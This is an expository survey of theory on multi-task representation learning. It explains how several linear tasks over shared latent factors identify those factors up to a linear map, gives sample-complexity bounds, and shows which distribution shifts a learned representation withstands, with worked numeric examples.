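# Learning representations from multiple tasks for out-of-distribution generalisation

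## Tasks, shared latent causes and shifted data

In multi-task representation learning, one model learns several prediction problems at once and computes a single set of internal features for all of them. Out-of-distribution (OOD) generalisation is a model's accuracy on data from a different distribution than its training data, such as scans from a hospital that supplied none of the training images. A body of theory, most of it published since 2022, connects the two through the observation that many labels can depend on the same few hidden causes. A model that has to predict all of those labels may have to represent the causes, and a predictor that uses the causes may remain accurate on new data where correlations specific to the training data no longer hold.

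### Hidden factors and their labels

3D Shapes is a dataset of computer-generated images, each showing a coloured object in a plain room. Six numbers determine each image: the hues of the floor, wall and object, plus scale, shape and orientation. With 10 values for each hue, 8 scales, 4 shapes and 15 orientations, there are 480,000 possible images. The six numbers are called latent, or hidden, factors because the learning algorithm receives the pixels but not the numbers.

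Lachapelle, Deleu and colleagues (2022), in *Synergies between Disentanglement and Sparsity*, turned these images into prediction tasks. For each task they drew six random weights, giving every weight an even chance of being zero, and computed an image's label as the weighted sum of its factors plus some Gaussian noise. One task might combine scale and wall hue and ignore everything else; another might combine shape, orientation and floor hue. In general form the model is

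x = g(z)

y_t = w_t · z + ε_t, for t = 1, …, k

Here z is the vector of d latent factors, g is the unknown process that turns factors into an input x, and w_t is the vector of weights for task t. The noise ε_t has mean zero and does not depend on z. In most versions g is invertible, so different factor values never produce the same input.

Labels are linear in the factors, but g can be arbitrarily nonlinear, so six numbers can produce a photograph-like image. For yes-or-no labels, Ahuja, Mahajan and colleagues (2022), in *Towards efficient representation identification in supervised learning*, convert the weighted sum of the factors into a probability and draw the label from it. They also defend having the factors generate the label, when most earlier theory had the label generate the factors. Their choice fits datasets where a person looks at an image and writes down what is in it.

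### Training, and what can go wrong on new data

In the learned model, an encoder h, usually a neural network, maps the input x to a feature vector h(x), the representation. Each task t has its own head, a linear predictor with weights v_t that outputs v_t · h(x). All tasks share the encoder, and training adjusts it using the errors on every task.

The standard way to train such a model, and the baseline for everything that follows, is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which chooses the encoder and heads that minimise the average loss on the training examples, with no other constraint. Baxter (2020), in *Theoretical Models of Learning to Learn*, a chapter that dates from the 1990s, explains why this is reasonable for a single task. The goal is a low expected loss over the whole distribution, but nobody can compute that, so ERM minimises the average over a sample instead. For yes-or-no labels,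 the gap between the expected loss and the sample average shrinks roughly like √(V/m), where m is the number of examples and V measures how rich the class of candidate models is. This bound applies only to fresh data from the training distribution.

Spurious features cause trouble because they predict the label in training, but their relation to it can change. If large objects mostly stand in front of red walls in the training images, wall hue predicts size, but it stops doing so if the walls are repainted at random. Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2018), in *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*, analyse a case small enough to work by hand. A cause X produces the label, Y = X + noise, and the label produces a further feature, S = γY + noise, where γ differs from place to place. If X and both noise terms have variance 1, and γ is 1 in training, the best linear predictor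 is (X + S)/2, with a mean squared error of 0.5, against 1 for X alone. In a place where γ is −1, the error of (X + S)/2 rises to 3.5, while the error of X alone stays at 1. ERM selects (X + S)/2 because its training loss is lower, and more data of the same kind would not change that.

### Many tasks and many environments

One can enrich a training set by adding more labels for the same inputs or by collecting inputs from more sources, and the two are easy to confuse.

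| | Many tasks | Many environments |
|---|---|---|
| What differs | the label | the data distribution |
| What stays the same | the latent factors behind the labels | the label to predict |
| Predictors | one head per task | one predictor for all |
| Example | tumour size, bone density and age from one hospital's scans | tumour size from the scans of five hospitals |

Inconsistent terminology makes this worse. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues use "task" and "domain" interchangeably for an environment as defined in the table, whereas in Baxter's theory an "environment" is a whole family of related tasks.

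Multi-task training also differs in method, because it fits a separate predictor for each task, as Lachapelle and colleagues note. Invariant risk minimisation, the best-known method for learning from many environments, looks for a representation on which a single predictor is optimal in every environment. Yao, Rancati and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying Causal Representation Learning with the Invariance Principle*, bring both under one framework based on what stays constant. This is the set of factors that both labels depend on in the case of two tasks, and the error of the best predictor in the case of two environments.

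In some models, both the label and the distribution of the factors change from task to task. *Leveraging Task Structures for Improved Identifiability in Neural Network Representations* (Chen, Horwood and colleagues, 2023) studies one such model. In each task, some factors cause the label and the rest are spurious factors that the label generates. Which factors are causal and which are spurious can change between tasks.

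### Two grades of recovery

A statistical model is identifiable when only one setting of its parameters fits the distribution of the data. Neural networks are not identifiable in this sense, because swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, together with their connections, changes the parameters but not the function. *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (Roeder, Metz and Kingma, 2020) therefore compares the functions that networks compute instead of their parameters, and allows those functions to differ to a limited extent. The two grades of identifiability that matter here are distinguished by how much difference they allow.

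Under linear identifiability, the learned representation is h(x) = Az, where z is the vector of true factors and A is an invertible matrix. The representation preserves all the factors, but each learned coordinate may mix several of them. Identifiability up to permutation and scaling is stricter, because each learned coordinate must correspond to one true factor, although the order and scale remain unknown. Such a representation is disentangled. Chen and colleagues call these two kinds "weak" and "strictly strong" identifiability.

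Two factors, size and hue, are enough to see the difference.

| | Separated factors | Linear mixture |
|---|---|---|
| First coordinate | −2 × hue | size + hue |
| Second coordinate | 0.5 × size | size − hue |
| Effect of raising size by 1 | second coordinate rises by 0.5 | both coordinates rise by 1 |
| Head weights for the label 3 × size | (0, 6) | (1.5, 1.5) |

Both representations predict the label perfectly. Lachapelle and colleagues prove more generally that an ordinary maximum-likelihood head makes identical predictions on either kind of representation, because it can absorb the matrix A into its weights. The weaker grade is therefore enough for prediction alone. The stricter grade matters when someone wants to remove a factor. If hue turns out to be spurious, one can delete the first coordinate of the separated representation and lose nothing else, whereas deleting either coordinate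 of the mixture also damages the information about size.

Roeder and colleagues give an example of the weaker grade. They trained two networks on the same text corpus and plotted each network's two-dimensional representations of the same held-out examples. The two sets of points looked different, but a single linear map, fitted afterwards, aligned them. This compares one network with another, however, and Ahuja and colleagues observe that agreement between training runs is different from recovering the true factors.

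### Measuring recovery

The usual score for the stricter grade is the mean correlation coefficient (MCC). One computes the correlation between every true factor and every learned coordinate, pairs them off one to one in the way that gives the highest total, ignores the signs and takes the average:

MCC = max over pairings π of (1/d) Σ_j |corr(z_j, h_π(j))|

A score of 1 means perfect recovery, which the separated representation in the example above achieves. The mixture scores 0.71 if size and hue are independent with equal variance, since each coordinate then correlates at 1/√2 with each factor. This is the lowest score any rotation of two such factors can get, so an MCC of 0.7 in two dimensions does not indicate 70% recovery.

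On 3D Shapes, Lachapelle and colleagues obtained an MCC of 0.99 with a penalty that pushes head weights towards zero, and 0.63 without it. When they varied one factor of the image at a time, only one coordinate changed in the representation learned with the penalty, while several changed in the one learned without it.

A low MCC can mean either that the representation is a harmless linear blend of the true factors or that it has lost a factor, so researchers also report a score for the weaker grade, which allows linear blending. Chen and colleagues compute "weak MCC" after fitting the linear map that best aligns the representation with the true factors, and "strong MCC" without that alignment. Lachapelle and colleagues regress the true factors on the learned coordinates and report the average correlation R, which is never below the MCC.

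Both kinds of score can be computed only when the true factors are known, which is rare for real data. Chen and colleagues trained the same model on molecular data five times from different random starts and computed the MCC between pairs of runs. This measures reproducibility, but the five runs could in principle agree on the wrong coordinates.

### Why unlabelled data do not suffice

The factors generally cannot be recovered from the inputs alone, even if they are known to be statistically independent. Hyvarinen and Pajunen (1999), in *Nonlinear independent component analysis*, proved that if the function g can be anything, there are always infinitely many solutions. *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* (2026) describes the construction. With two observed variables, the first new number is the quantile of x₁, the share of the data that lies below it. The second is the quantile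 of x₂ among data points with the same x₁. These numbers are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and together they determine x, so they formally qualify as independent factors. Yet the first is only x₁ on a new scale. In images, the brightness of one pixel would therefore count as a hidden cause. Any rearrangement of the unit square that preserves area and keeps the two numbers independent gives another solution.

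*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) sharpened the result by showing that, for any two or more independent factors z, there are infinitely many invertible functions f such that f(z) has exactly the same distribution as z, although every coordinate of f(z) depends on every factor. For example, a round Gaussian cloud of points looks the same after a 45-degree rotation, but each new axis mixes both old ones. A generator that first undoes the rotation and then applies g produces the same images as g, equally often. Any representation a method returns is therefore entangled with respect to at least one of the two generators, and no number of images can show which generator is the real one.

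The theorem covers arbitrary generators, but real ones may have structure that helps to recover the factors. *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (2022) proves that the factors can be recovered without labels under added assumptions about how they mix, such as sparsity. But when Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models with six unsupervised methods on seven datasets, the random seed and the tuning settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method. They also could not tell good models from bad ones without the true factors.

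Labels help identify z because they are additional measurements of it. Unlabelled images cannot rule out some nonlinear scramblings f(z). Because the labels are linear in z, they are generally not linear in f(z), so linear heads on f(z) fail to fit them. With enough different tasks, only linear scramblings fit all the labels. These include rotations, because rotating the factors and the task weights together leaves every label unchanged. Labels alone therefore identify z only up to a linear transformation (linear identifiability), and separating the factors requires extra assumptions.

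### Where the idea came from

Early theory of learning from many tasks focused on reducing the data needed per task. *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (Baxter, 2011; first published in 2000) considers a learner that draws tasks from a family, such as recognising each of many handwritten characters, and looks for features that suit the whole family. With n tasks, the number of examples needed per task scales as a + b/n, where a is the number that would suffice if the right features were already known and b reflects the number of possible feature sets. If a is 50 and b is 10,000, then, ignoring constants, a single task needs about 10,050 examples, while each of 100 tasks needs about 150. With enough training tasks, the features are also likely to suit new tasks from the same family.

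Rich Caruana's 1997 work on multitask learning had a more practical aim. As Baxter describes it, Caruana trained a network with extra outputs for related tasks in order to improve its accuracy on one main task.

In *Representation Learning*, Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012) proposed that a few hidden causes, or factors, explain the input, and that tasks can help one another because they depend on overlapping subsets of these factors. Since nobody knows in advance which subset a future task will need, they advised learning features that "disentangle as many factors as possible". *Deep Learning of Representations* (2013) adds the conjecture that a new task which depends on only one or a few factors would be quick to learn from such features. Neither this conjecture nor Baxter's bounds established that training on several tasks recovers the factors, or that the result holds when the distribution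 changes.

Later work has studied three questions that this left open. How many tasks does training need, relative to the number of latent factors, before the encoder has to represent all of them? Under which changes in the data does a predictor built on that encoder stay accurate? And how much more accurate is that predictor on shifted data than a model trained by ERM on only the task of interest?

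## How many tasks it takes to recover the latent space

If d latent factors generate the labels, d tasks with linearly independent weight vectors are enough to recover those factors up to an invertible linear map. Linear independence means that no weight vector is a weighted sum of the others. The proof takes a few lines of linear algebra and works for any encoder, however nonlinear, but it assumes unlimited data. With limited labels, accuracy also depends on how much the tasks differ and on how far their number exceeds d.

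### The counting argument

Consider two models with different encoders, h and h′, each with d output coordinates. For task t, one model applies head weights w_t to h(x), and the other applies w′_t to h′(x). Suppose that both predict the same value for every task on every input:

w_t · h(x) = w′_t · h′(x)

Choose d tasks whose weight vectors w_t are linearly independent. Stack these vectors as the rows of a d × d matrix W, and stack the vectors w′_t for the same tasks as the rows of W′. The d equations become

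W h(x) = W′ h′(x)

A square matrix with linearly independent rows has an inverse, so

h(x) = W⁻¹W′ h′(x)

The fixed matrix M = W⁻¹W′ maps the output of h′ to the output of h for every input, even when both encoders are complicated neural networks.

We must still show that M is invertible, so that one can also go from h to h′. For this, the outputs of h must span the whole d-dimensional space, which means that there are d inputs whose representations under h are linearly independent. Let H be the matrix with these representations as its columns, and let H′ be the corresponding matrix for the same inputs under h′. Then H = M H′. Since H is invertible, and a product of square matrices is invertible only if every factor is, M must be invertible.

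Chen and colleagues prove this as their Theorem 3.2. They assume a shared encoder with linear heads and Gaussian labels whose variance is fixed for each task, so two models that assign the same distribution to a label must also predict the same mean. Their Corollary 3.3 puts the truth in the place of one of the two models. It requires that

- the input determines the true factors, z = h*(x), and these span the d-dimensional space;
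- d tasks have linearly independent true weight vectors;
- training reaches the best possible likelihood, so that the learned label distribution equals the true one for every task and input.

The learned representation is then h(x) = Az for some invertible matrix A, which is linear identifiability. The corollary also assumes that the training problem has a unique solution. This can only mean that the predictions are unique, since the heads can undo any invertible matrix applied to the representation.

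Theorem 3.2 is stated slightly too broadly. It allows the independent weights to belong to either model, but the proof needs them in the same model as the spanning representation. Suppose h(x) = (z₁, z₂) and the two tasks are z₁ and 2z₁. Another encoder, h′(x) = (z₁, 2z₁), with heads (1, 0) and (0, 1), makes the same predictions. The outputs of h span the plane and the heads on h′ are independent, but h′ does not encode z₂. Corollary 3.3 avoids this by placing both conditions on the true model.

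The spanning condition fails only when the factors satisfy the same exact linear equation in every training input, for example if size and hue are always equal. Strong correlation does not violate the condition, because a few exceptional images are enough to span the space. Even when the condition fails, z = M h(x) holds on the training inputs, so a linear head can still compute every factor for those inputs. But the encoder then has a spare coordinate, which may contain something unrelated to the factors.

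### Versions with other kinds of labels

Lachapelle and colleagues reach the same conclusion from almost the same conditions. Their Assumption 3.3 places the spanning condition on the true representation. Their Assumption 3.4 is that the tasks' weight matrices together contain d linearly independent rows. A task with several outputs has a row of weights for each, so one task can supply more than one of the d rows. They require only that different parameter values give different label distributions, not that the labels are Gaussian. The distribution of inputs may also change from task to task, as long as the set of possible inputs stays the same.

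For classification, Roeder and colleagues count classes instead of tasks. In their models, the probability of an answer y is proportional to exp(f(x) · g(y)), where f(x) is the representation of the input and g(y) is a vector for the answer. The data fix only the ratios between these probabilities, and the logarithm of the ratio between answers A and B is

(g(y_A) − g(y_B)) · f(x)

The difference between two answer vectors therefore serves as a task's weight vector. K classes give at most K − 1 independent differences, so a representation with d coordinates needs at least d + 1 classes. A ten-class image classifier can identify at most nine coordinates in this way, whereas a language model that predicts the next word from a vocabulary of thousands has plenty of classes.

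Roeder and colleagues require d independent differences in both models, so they don't need the spanning condition. This requirement is harder to justify when one model is the truth and the other is a trained network. They argue that it is mild because random initial weights satisfy it with probability 1, but training could still push the answer vectors into a smaller space.

### An example with three factors

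Suppose there are three factors and the training tasks have weight vectors (1, 0, 1), (0, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 2). Without noise, the labels are

y₁ = z₁ + z₃

y₂ = z₂ + z₃

y₃ = z₁ + z₂ + 2z₃

Since y₃ = y₁ + y₂, the label y₃ adds no information beyond y₁ and y₂. The task matrix therefore has only two linearly independent rows, so its rank is 2. Chen and colleagues call this rank the effective number of tasks.

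If z₁ and z₂ rise by 1 and z₃ falls by 1, all three labels stay the same. Movement along the direction (1, 1, −1) is therefore invisible in the labels, and an encoder could output

h(x) = (z₁ + s, z₂ + s, z₃ − s)

where s is any function of the image. The original weight vectors, used as heads, would still predict every label perfectly. With s = z₃, the output is (z₁ + z₃, z₂ + z₃, 0), and z₃ is no longer available separately. With s equal to the brightness of one pixel, that brightness contaminates all three coordinates. The training loss is the same in each case, so which encoder comes out depends on the architecture, the initial weights and the optimiser. One can build such an encoder whenever the rank is below d. Having d independent tasks is therefore necessary as well as sufficient if labels are the only source of information about the factors.

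The new tasks that the representation still supports are those whose weights are a weighted sum of the training vectors, which in this example have the form (a, b, a + b). One such task is z₁ − z₂, which equals y₁ − y₂, even though it was not a training task.

The task "predict z₃", with weights (0, 0, 1), does not qualify. If the factors are independent with variance 1, the best linear prediction of z₃ from the training labels is (y₁ + y₂)/3, with a mean squared error of 1/3. This prediction equals (z₁ + z₂ + 2z₃)/3, so it relies on z₁ and z₂, which don't affect the target. In new data where z₁ and z₂ both equal −z₃, the prediction is always 0 and the error rises to 1.

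Replacing the task (1, 1, 2) with (0, 0, 1) raises the rank to 3. Now z₃ = y₃, z₁ = y₁ − y₃ and z₂ = y₂ − y₃, so the labels determine every factor. Any new linear task is therefore a linear combination of the training tasks. For example, 2z₁ − z₂ + 3z₃ = 2y₁ − y₂ + 2y₃.

### From one task to more tasks than factors

With one task, the labels determine a single number, w · z. An encoder that computes only this number reaches the lowest possible loss, so ERM does not require the network to represent anything else. Ahuja and colleagues recover all factors from one task, but only under strong assumptions about the factors and the learner.

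With k independent tasks and d factors, where k is less than d, the labels determine k combinations of the factors and leave d − k directions free. For example, four independent tasks on the six factors of 3D Shapes would leave two directions free. The representation may still be good enough if later tasks depend on the same four combinations.

**As many tasks as factors** are enough if the tasks' weight vectors are linearly independent. Weights drawn at random from a continuous distribution, such as a Gaussian, give independent vectors with probability 1, but sparse weights may not. With six factors, six tasks and an even chance that each weight is zero, as in the 3D Shapes experiments, about one draw in six includes a task that ignores every factor or a factor that appears in no task, which makes the rank of the weight matrix less than 6.

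With exactly d independent tasks and unlimited data, the factors can be recovered up to an invertible linear map even without a shared encoder. One could train a separate network for each task and list their d predictions side by side.

Having more tasks than factors does not change the theorem's conclusion, because the rank cannot exceed d. The additional tasks do help if some tasks are redundant, and they supply more labels for learning the encoder.

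Redundancy also occurs in real label sets. QM9 is a dataset of 134,000 small organic molecules with 12 computed properties each. Two of these are the HOMO and LUMO energy levels, and a third is the difference between them. The 12 tasks therefore give at most 11 independent weight vectors.

Chen and colleagues trained models on QM9 with increasing numbers of latent coordinates. After linear alignment, the representations from different training runs agreed well for up to eight coordinates, but agreement fell sharply beyond that. They conclude that the effective number of tasks is below 12, and they reason similarly about 80 properties of superconductors. However, the drop is only indirect evidence of the rank, because noise or difficult optimisation could also make the runs disagree.

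### Tasks that almost repeat one another

Rank is all or nothing, but tasks can also be independent by a small margin. In the three-factor example, change the redundant weight vector (1, 1, 2) to (1, 1, 2.1). The rank is now 3 and the theorem applies, because

z₃ = 10 (y₃ − y₁ − y₂)

Suppose, however, that the model predicts each label with an independent error of variance e². The variances of the three errors add up to 3e², and the factor of 10 multiplies this by 100, so the recovered z₃ has an error variance of 300e². If the third weight vector were (0, 0, 1), the error variance would be e².

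The smallest singular value of the task matrix, σ_min, measures this margin. It is the shortest length to which the matrix can shrink a vector of length 1. If the vector of prediction errors has length ε, the error in the recovered factors can be as large as ε/σ_min.

*Few-Shot Learning via Learning the Representation, Provably* (Du, Hu and colleagues, 2020) also uses a softer measure of rank, called the intrinsic rank. It is the square of the sum of the singular values divided by the sum of their squares, and it never exceeds the ordinary rank.

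| Third weight vector | Rank | σ_min | Intrinsic rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 2) | 2 | 0 | 1.6 |
| (1, 1, 2.1) | 3 | 0.03 | 1.6 |
| (0, 0, 1) | 3 | 0.52 | 2.4 |

By this measure, the nearly redundant task is hardly better than the fully redundant one. But a low intrinsic rank can help. In the analysis by Du and colleagues, it makes the shared features easier to learn, because they assume that the new task uses the same directions as the training tasks, in similar proportions. It doesn't help with a new task that depends on a direction the training tasks barely use.

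### How many labels: a parameter count

A simple linear case illustrates the effect of limited data. Suppose each input consists of p = 100 numbers, and d = 5 factors are unknown linear combinations of them. There are k = 50 tasks with n = 200 labels each, and the label noise has variance σ². The estimate below is a heuristic based on ordinary least-squares regression, where the average error on the training inputs, beyond the unavoidable noise, is σ² times the number of parameters divided by the number of labels.

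A separate regression for each task fits 100 parameters to 200 labels, which gives an error of 0.5σ². On new inputs from a Gaussian distribution, the error would be about twice as large.

A shared model has 5 × 100 = 500 parameters in the encoder and 50 × 5 = 250 in the heads. Of these 750, 25 are redundant because linear identifiability leaves an invertible 5 × 5 matrix undetermined. The other 725 are estimated from all 10,000 labels, so the error is about 0.07σ², roughly a seventh of the error of separate regressions.

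Of the 725 parameters, 475 specify which five-dimensional subspace of the inputs matters, and 250 specify the heads. As in Baxter's bound, more tasks reduce only the cost of the shared part, here the subspace. With 200 labels per task, the estimates are:

| Tasks | Cost of the subspace | Cost of the heads | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.475σ² | 0.025σ² | 0.50σ² |
| 10 | 0.238σ² | 0.025σ² | 0.26σ² |
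| 50 | 0.048σ² | 0.025σ² | 0.07σ² |
| 500 | 0.005σ² | 0.025σ² | 0.03σ² |

With five tasks, the shared model is no better than five separate regressions. Any five weight vectors lie in some five-dimensional subspace, so assuming five shared factors does not restrict them. Although d independent tasks identify the d factors, in this linear case the shared model can need less data than separate regressions only with more than d tasks.

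The benefit is larger for a new task with few labels. With 20 labels, ordinary regression on 100 inputs has no unique solution, while a head on the five learned features has an error of about (5/20)σ² = 0.25σ², plus about 0.05σ² for the imperfect subspace. The advantage disappears at about 2,000 labels. With more than that, regression on all 100 inputs is more accurate because the learned features are slightly wrong.

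### What the theorems add

The parameter count does not account for how diverse the tasks are, and it applies only to linear encoders. *The Benefit of Multitask Representation Learning* (Maurer, Pontil and Romera-Paredes, 2015) proves bounds for very general encoders and heads. These bounds compare the learned model with the best one in the chosen class, so they do not require that a good shared representation exists.

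For the training tasks, their bound on the average excess error has two main terms. The term for learning the representation is on the order of 1/√(nk) for many common encoder classes, so every label from every task helps shrink it. The term for learning the heads is on the order of 1/√n.

For new tasks, Maurer and colleagues assume that all tasks are drawn at random from one distribution. With k training tasks, the error from learning the representation then falls only as 1/√k, however many labels each training task has. More labels cannot always help. Suppose a factor matters in only one task out of k, on average. There is about a 37% chance that all k training tasks miss it, in which case more labels for those tasks cannot reveal it. A new task then needs the missing factor with probability 1/k, which adds an expected error of order 1/k. This limit applies even when the model class contains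 the true predictors. Du and colleagues note that without that assumption, the limit is of order 1/√k.

To get past this limit, Du and colleagues replace random sampling with a condition on the tasks themselves. Their Assumption 4.3 requires the squared smallest singular value of the task matrix to be at least a constant times k/d. If all weight vectors have roughly the same length, this means that the tasks cover every direction about equally well. For linear encoders, the excess error on a new task with n₀ labels is then, up to constants and logarithms,

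σ² (dp/(nk) + d/n₀)

The term dp/(nk) comes from learning the subspace and d/n₀ from fitting the new head, much as in the parameter count. All nk labels now contribute to learning the encoder. The theorem requires k to be at least 2d, although identification needs only d tasks. The factor of two probably comes from the proof, which considers the true and learned representations together, and these can span up to 2d dimensions. Each training task must also have more labels than there are inputs.

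For nonlinear encoders, Du and colleagues obtain a bound of the same form, in which a measure of the encoder class's complexity replaces dp. They assume that all tasks have the same input distribution and that training finds the best possible encoder. For large neural networks, the complexity term can be so big that the bound indicates how error scales but is too loose to estimate its actual value.

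In *Provable Meta-Learning of Linear Representations*, Tripuraneni, Jin and Jordan (2020) give a bound that depends explicitly on task diversity. They measure diversity by ν, which is σ_min²/k for weight vectors of roughly unit length. It is about 1/d when the tasks are well spread and 0 when they miss a direction. In the second case, they point out, the data contain no information about the missing feature.

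Their method finds the subspace without iterative training. It averages the matrices y²xxᵀ over all labelled examples and takes the d directions in which the average is largest. To see why this works, suppose the label is y = x₁ plus noise of variance 1, and the inputs are independent standard Gaussians. The average of y²x₁² is 4 and the average of y²x₂² is 2, so the method picks the x₁ direction. The method pools examples without first fitting each task, so it can succeed even when each task has too few labels to be learned alone. A constant number of labels per task is enough if the number of tasks is of order dp, up to logarithmic factors.

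For well-spread tasks, the resulting error on a new task is of order d²p/(nk) + d/n₀. The first term, which comes from estimating the subspace, is d times larger than in the bound of Du and colleagues. Their bound averages over new tasks, while this one holds for any particular new task, including one that depends entirely on the least accurately estimated direction. For a fixed new task, their bound also grows and includes a further term, d²/n, that more tasks do not reduce.

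Tripuraneni and colleagues also apply the theory of Maurer and colleagues to linear features and get a representation term of order d√p/√k. With the numbers from the parameter count, and ignoring constants and logarithms, this term is about 7, while d²p/(nk) is 0.25. Reducing the first term to 0.25 would take 40,000 tasks instead of 50. Most of this difference comes from the extra assumptions about the tasks and inputs.

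No cleverer algorithm can remove the need for diversity. Tripuraneni and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the squared error of the estimated subspace is at least of the order of the larger of two quantities:

1/(νnk) and dp/(nk)

Here the error is the sine of the largest angle between the true and estimated subspaces. The quantity dp/(nk) reflects the number of parameters to estimate, and 1/(νnk) grows without limit as the tasks become redundant. The upper bound has a worse dependence on ν than this lower bound, so the analysis does not settle exactly how much poorly spread tasks increase the error.

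Gradient-based training has a weaker guarantee. Tripuraneni and colleagues show that every local minimum of a regularised training loss, within a bounded region, lies close to the true subspace. But the result requires at least on the order of d⁴ times the larger of p and k labels, even for well-spread tasks. In the running example this is 62,500 labels, ignoring constants and logarithms, and only 10,000 are available. Training may well succeed with fewer labels than the theorem requires, but the theorem does not cover that case.

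Most of these results apply to new inputs from the same distribution as the training inputs. The linear bound of Du and colleagues also covers a new task with a different input distribution, provided that the training inputs have at least a fraction c of the new inputs' variance in every direction. The term for error in estimating the subspace then grows by a factor of 1/c. If the new inputs have ten times the variance of the training inputs in some direction, c is at most 0.1 and this term is at least ten times larger. If the new inputs vary in a direction in which the training inputs do not, c is 0 and the bound gives no guarantee.

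## Which distribution shifts the learned representation withstands

Linear identifiability, h(x) = Az, describes the encoder on the training inputs. It does not by itself guarantee accurate predictions on shifted data, because a shift can change the factors, the labels or the process that turns factors into inputs. Arjovsky (2019), in *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning*, calls OOD generalisation unsolvable without assumptions about the task. An argument from identifiability to OOD generalisation must therefore state what the shift leaves unchanged.

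### From recovered factors to stable predictions

Suppose that h(x) = Az still holds in a new environment and that the labels there are y = w · z + ε, where the noise ε is independent of z. Give the head the weights v = (A⁻¹)ᵀw. Its prediction is then

v · h(x) = w · A⁻¹Az = w · z

The error is ε for every input, so the mean squared error equals the noise variance whatever distribution z has. This argument relies on three conditions:

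- The encoder still computes Az on the new inputs. This follows if g is unchanged and z stays inside the training support, the set of factor values that the training distribution can produce.
- The label still equals w · z plus unpredictable noise.
- Training gave the head the weights v. ERM with enough data does this, unless some factor carries information about the noise.

### Five shifts

| What changes | Old head | Head refitted on a few new labels |
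|---|---|---|
| The distribution of z, inside the training support | works | works, but is unnecessary |
| z leaves the training support | no guarantee | no guarantee |
| A spurious factor's relation to the label | fails if it uses that factor | works |
| The label rule | fails | works if the new rule is linear in z |
| The map g from z to x | usually fails | works only if the change acts linearly on z |

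If the training images show mostly small objects and the new ones mostly large objects, but both sets contain every size, only how often each size appears has changed. The encoder and head are correct for each image, so they remain correct for any mixture of those images. The factors may also become more or less correlated.

Training does not constrain the encoder outside the support, so the features the old head receives there may no longer equal Az. New labels help only if those features still happen to be linear in z.

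Whether a spurious factor does harm depends on why it predicts the label. Suppose the label depends only on size, and large objects usually stand in front of red walls. Wall hue then predicts the label only because it correlates with size. With unlimited data, the best head gives hue a weight of zero, so changing the wall hue does not harm its predictions.

The dangerous case is a factor that carries information about the label's noise, usually because the label helps to produce it. In the example from Rojas-Carulla and colleagues with Y = X + noise and S = γY + noise, the best head for γ = 1 is (X + S)/2. For another value of γ, its mean squared error is

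((1 − γ)² + (2 − γ)² + 1)/4

The error of X alone is always 1, so the old head has a lower error than X alone when γ is between about 0.38 and 2.62, and a higher error outside that range. Having both X and S in the representation does not prevent this failure, because the head still minimises the training loss, but it makes the failure easy to repair. At γ = −1, the best head is (X − S)/2, with an error of 0.5, and fitting its two weights takes few labels.

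Ignoring S is safer but not always more accurate. If γ varies around 1 with variance s², the old head's average error is 0.5 + s²/2, so using X alone gives a lower average error only when s² exceeds 1. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues prove that a predictor restricted to features with a stable relation to the label has the lowest worst-case error. In their Gaussian model, it also has a lower average error than a predictor fitted to the pooled data when γ is centred on zero. If γ is centred elsewhere, this holds only when γ varies enough.

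A changed label rule replaces w with new weights w′. If a hospital's severity score changes from 2 × size + density to size + 3 × density, and the two factors are independent with variance 1, the old head's error rises by 1² + 2² = 5. Refitting the head requires learning only one weight per factor, but the training tasks must have covered the directions that the new rule uses, and a linear head cannot represent a rule such as size × density. Without new labels, the head cannot be corrected. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) allows the amount of noise in the label to change between environments, but excludes arbitrary changes to the label's equation because these make prediction impossible.

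If g changes to g′, the encoder outputs A g⁻¹(g′(z)), provided that g could have produced the new input. Suppose brightness is a factor and a new scanner multiplies it by 1.2. The output is still linear in z, so a refitted head can undo the change. If the scanner instead shows every brightness above some limit as the same white, no head can recover differences above that limit. Theories of generalisation across environments usually assume that g stays fixed, as in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) and *Concept Modulation Models* (Yi, Lu and colleagues, 2026).

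### Why a linear mixture is enough

None of this requires the learned coordinates to match individual factors. An unregularised head absorbs A into its weights, so if the best fit is unique, it makes the same predictions from a linear mixture of the factors as from the separated factors (Proposition 2.2 of Lachapelle and colleagues). This holds for small datasets as well as large ones, and on shifted inputs wherever h(x) = Az. Separating the factors therefore does not make such a head more robust.

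The equivalence can fail when there are fewer labels than features, because many heads then fit perfectly and the choice between them may depend on A. It can also fail when training penalises the weights. For example, if the mixture has coordinates size + hue and 0.1 × (size − hue), the label 3 × size requires the weights 1.5 and 15, and a penalty on squared weights shrinks the second far more than the first. The head then predicts partly from hue, which is unrelated to the label. A penalty that favours zero weights also breaks the equivalence, and can favour separated factors.

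### The gap to single-task ERM

Extra tasks bring no theoretical advantage when the task stays the same, data is unlimited, and the shift adds no inputs outside the training support. A sufficiently flexible network trained by ERM on one task learns the best prediction for each training input, which is w · z. It may discard every other combination of the factors, which this task does not need. Its predictions stay correct when the frequency of each input changes. If a factor carries information about the label's noise, both single-task ERM and a multi-task model with an ERM head use it, and both fail when the relation between the factor and the noise changes.

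With limited data, the shift matters even inside the support. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, study models whose form is correct when only the input distribution changes. They prove that ordinary maximum likelihood on n training examples has an excess error of order

Tr(I_T I_S⁻¹)/n

up to a logarithmic factor. I_S and I_T are the Fisher information matrices for the training and new inputs, which measure how precisely such inputs would determine the parameters. For a linear head on known factors, the formula has a simple origin. If a direction has variance s² in training, the estimate of its weight has an error variance of about σ²/(ns²), where σ² is the variance of the label noise. On new data where that direction has variance t², this adds

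σ²t²/(ns²)

to the prediction error. If the variance stays at 0.1, the cost is σ²/n. If it rises from 0.1 to 1, the cost is 10σ²/n, so an error along that direction costs ten times as much. With five directions, four of them unchanged, the total rises from 5σ²/n to 14σ²/n. For five factors with variance 1 in training, moving the mean by three standard deviations has the same effect, because the squared length of the move, 9, adds to the original 5.

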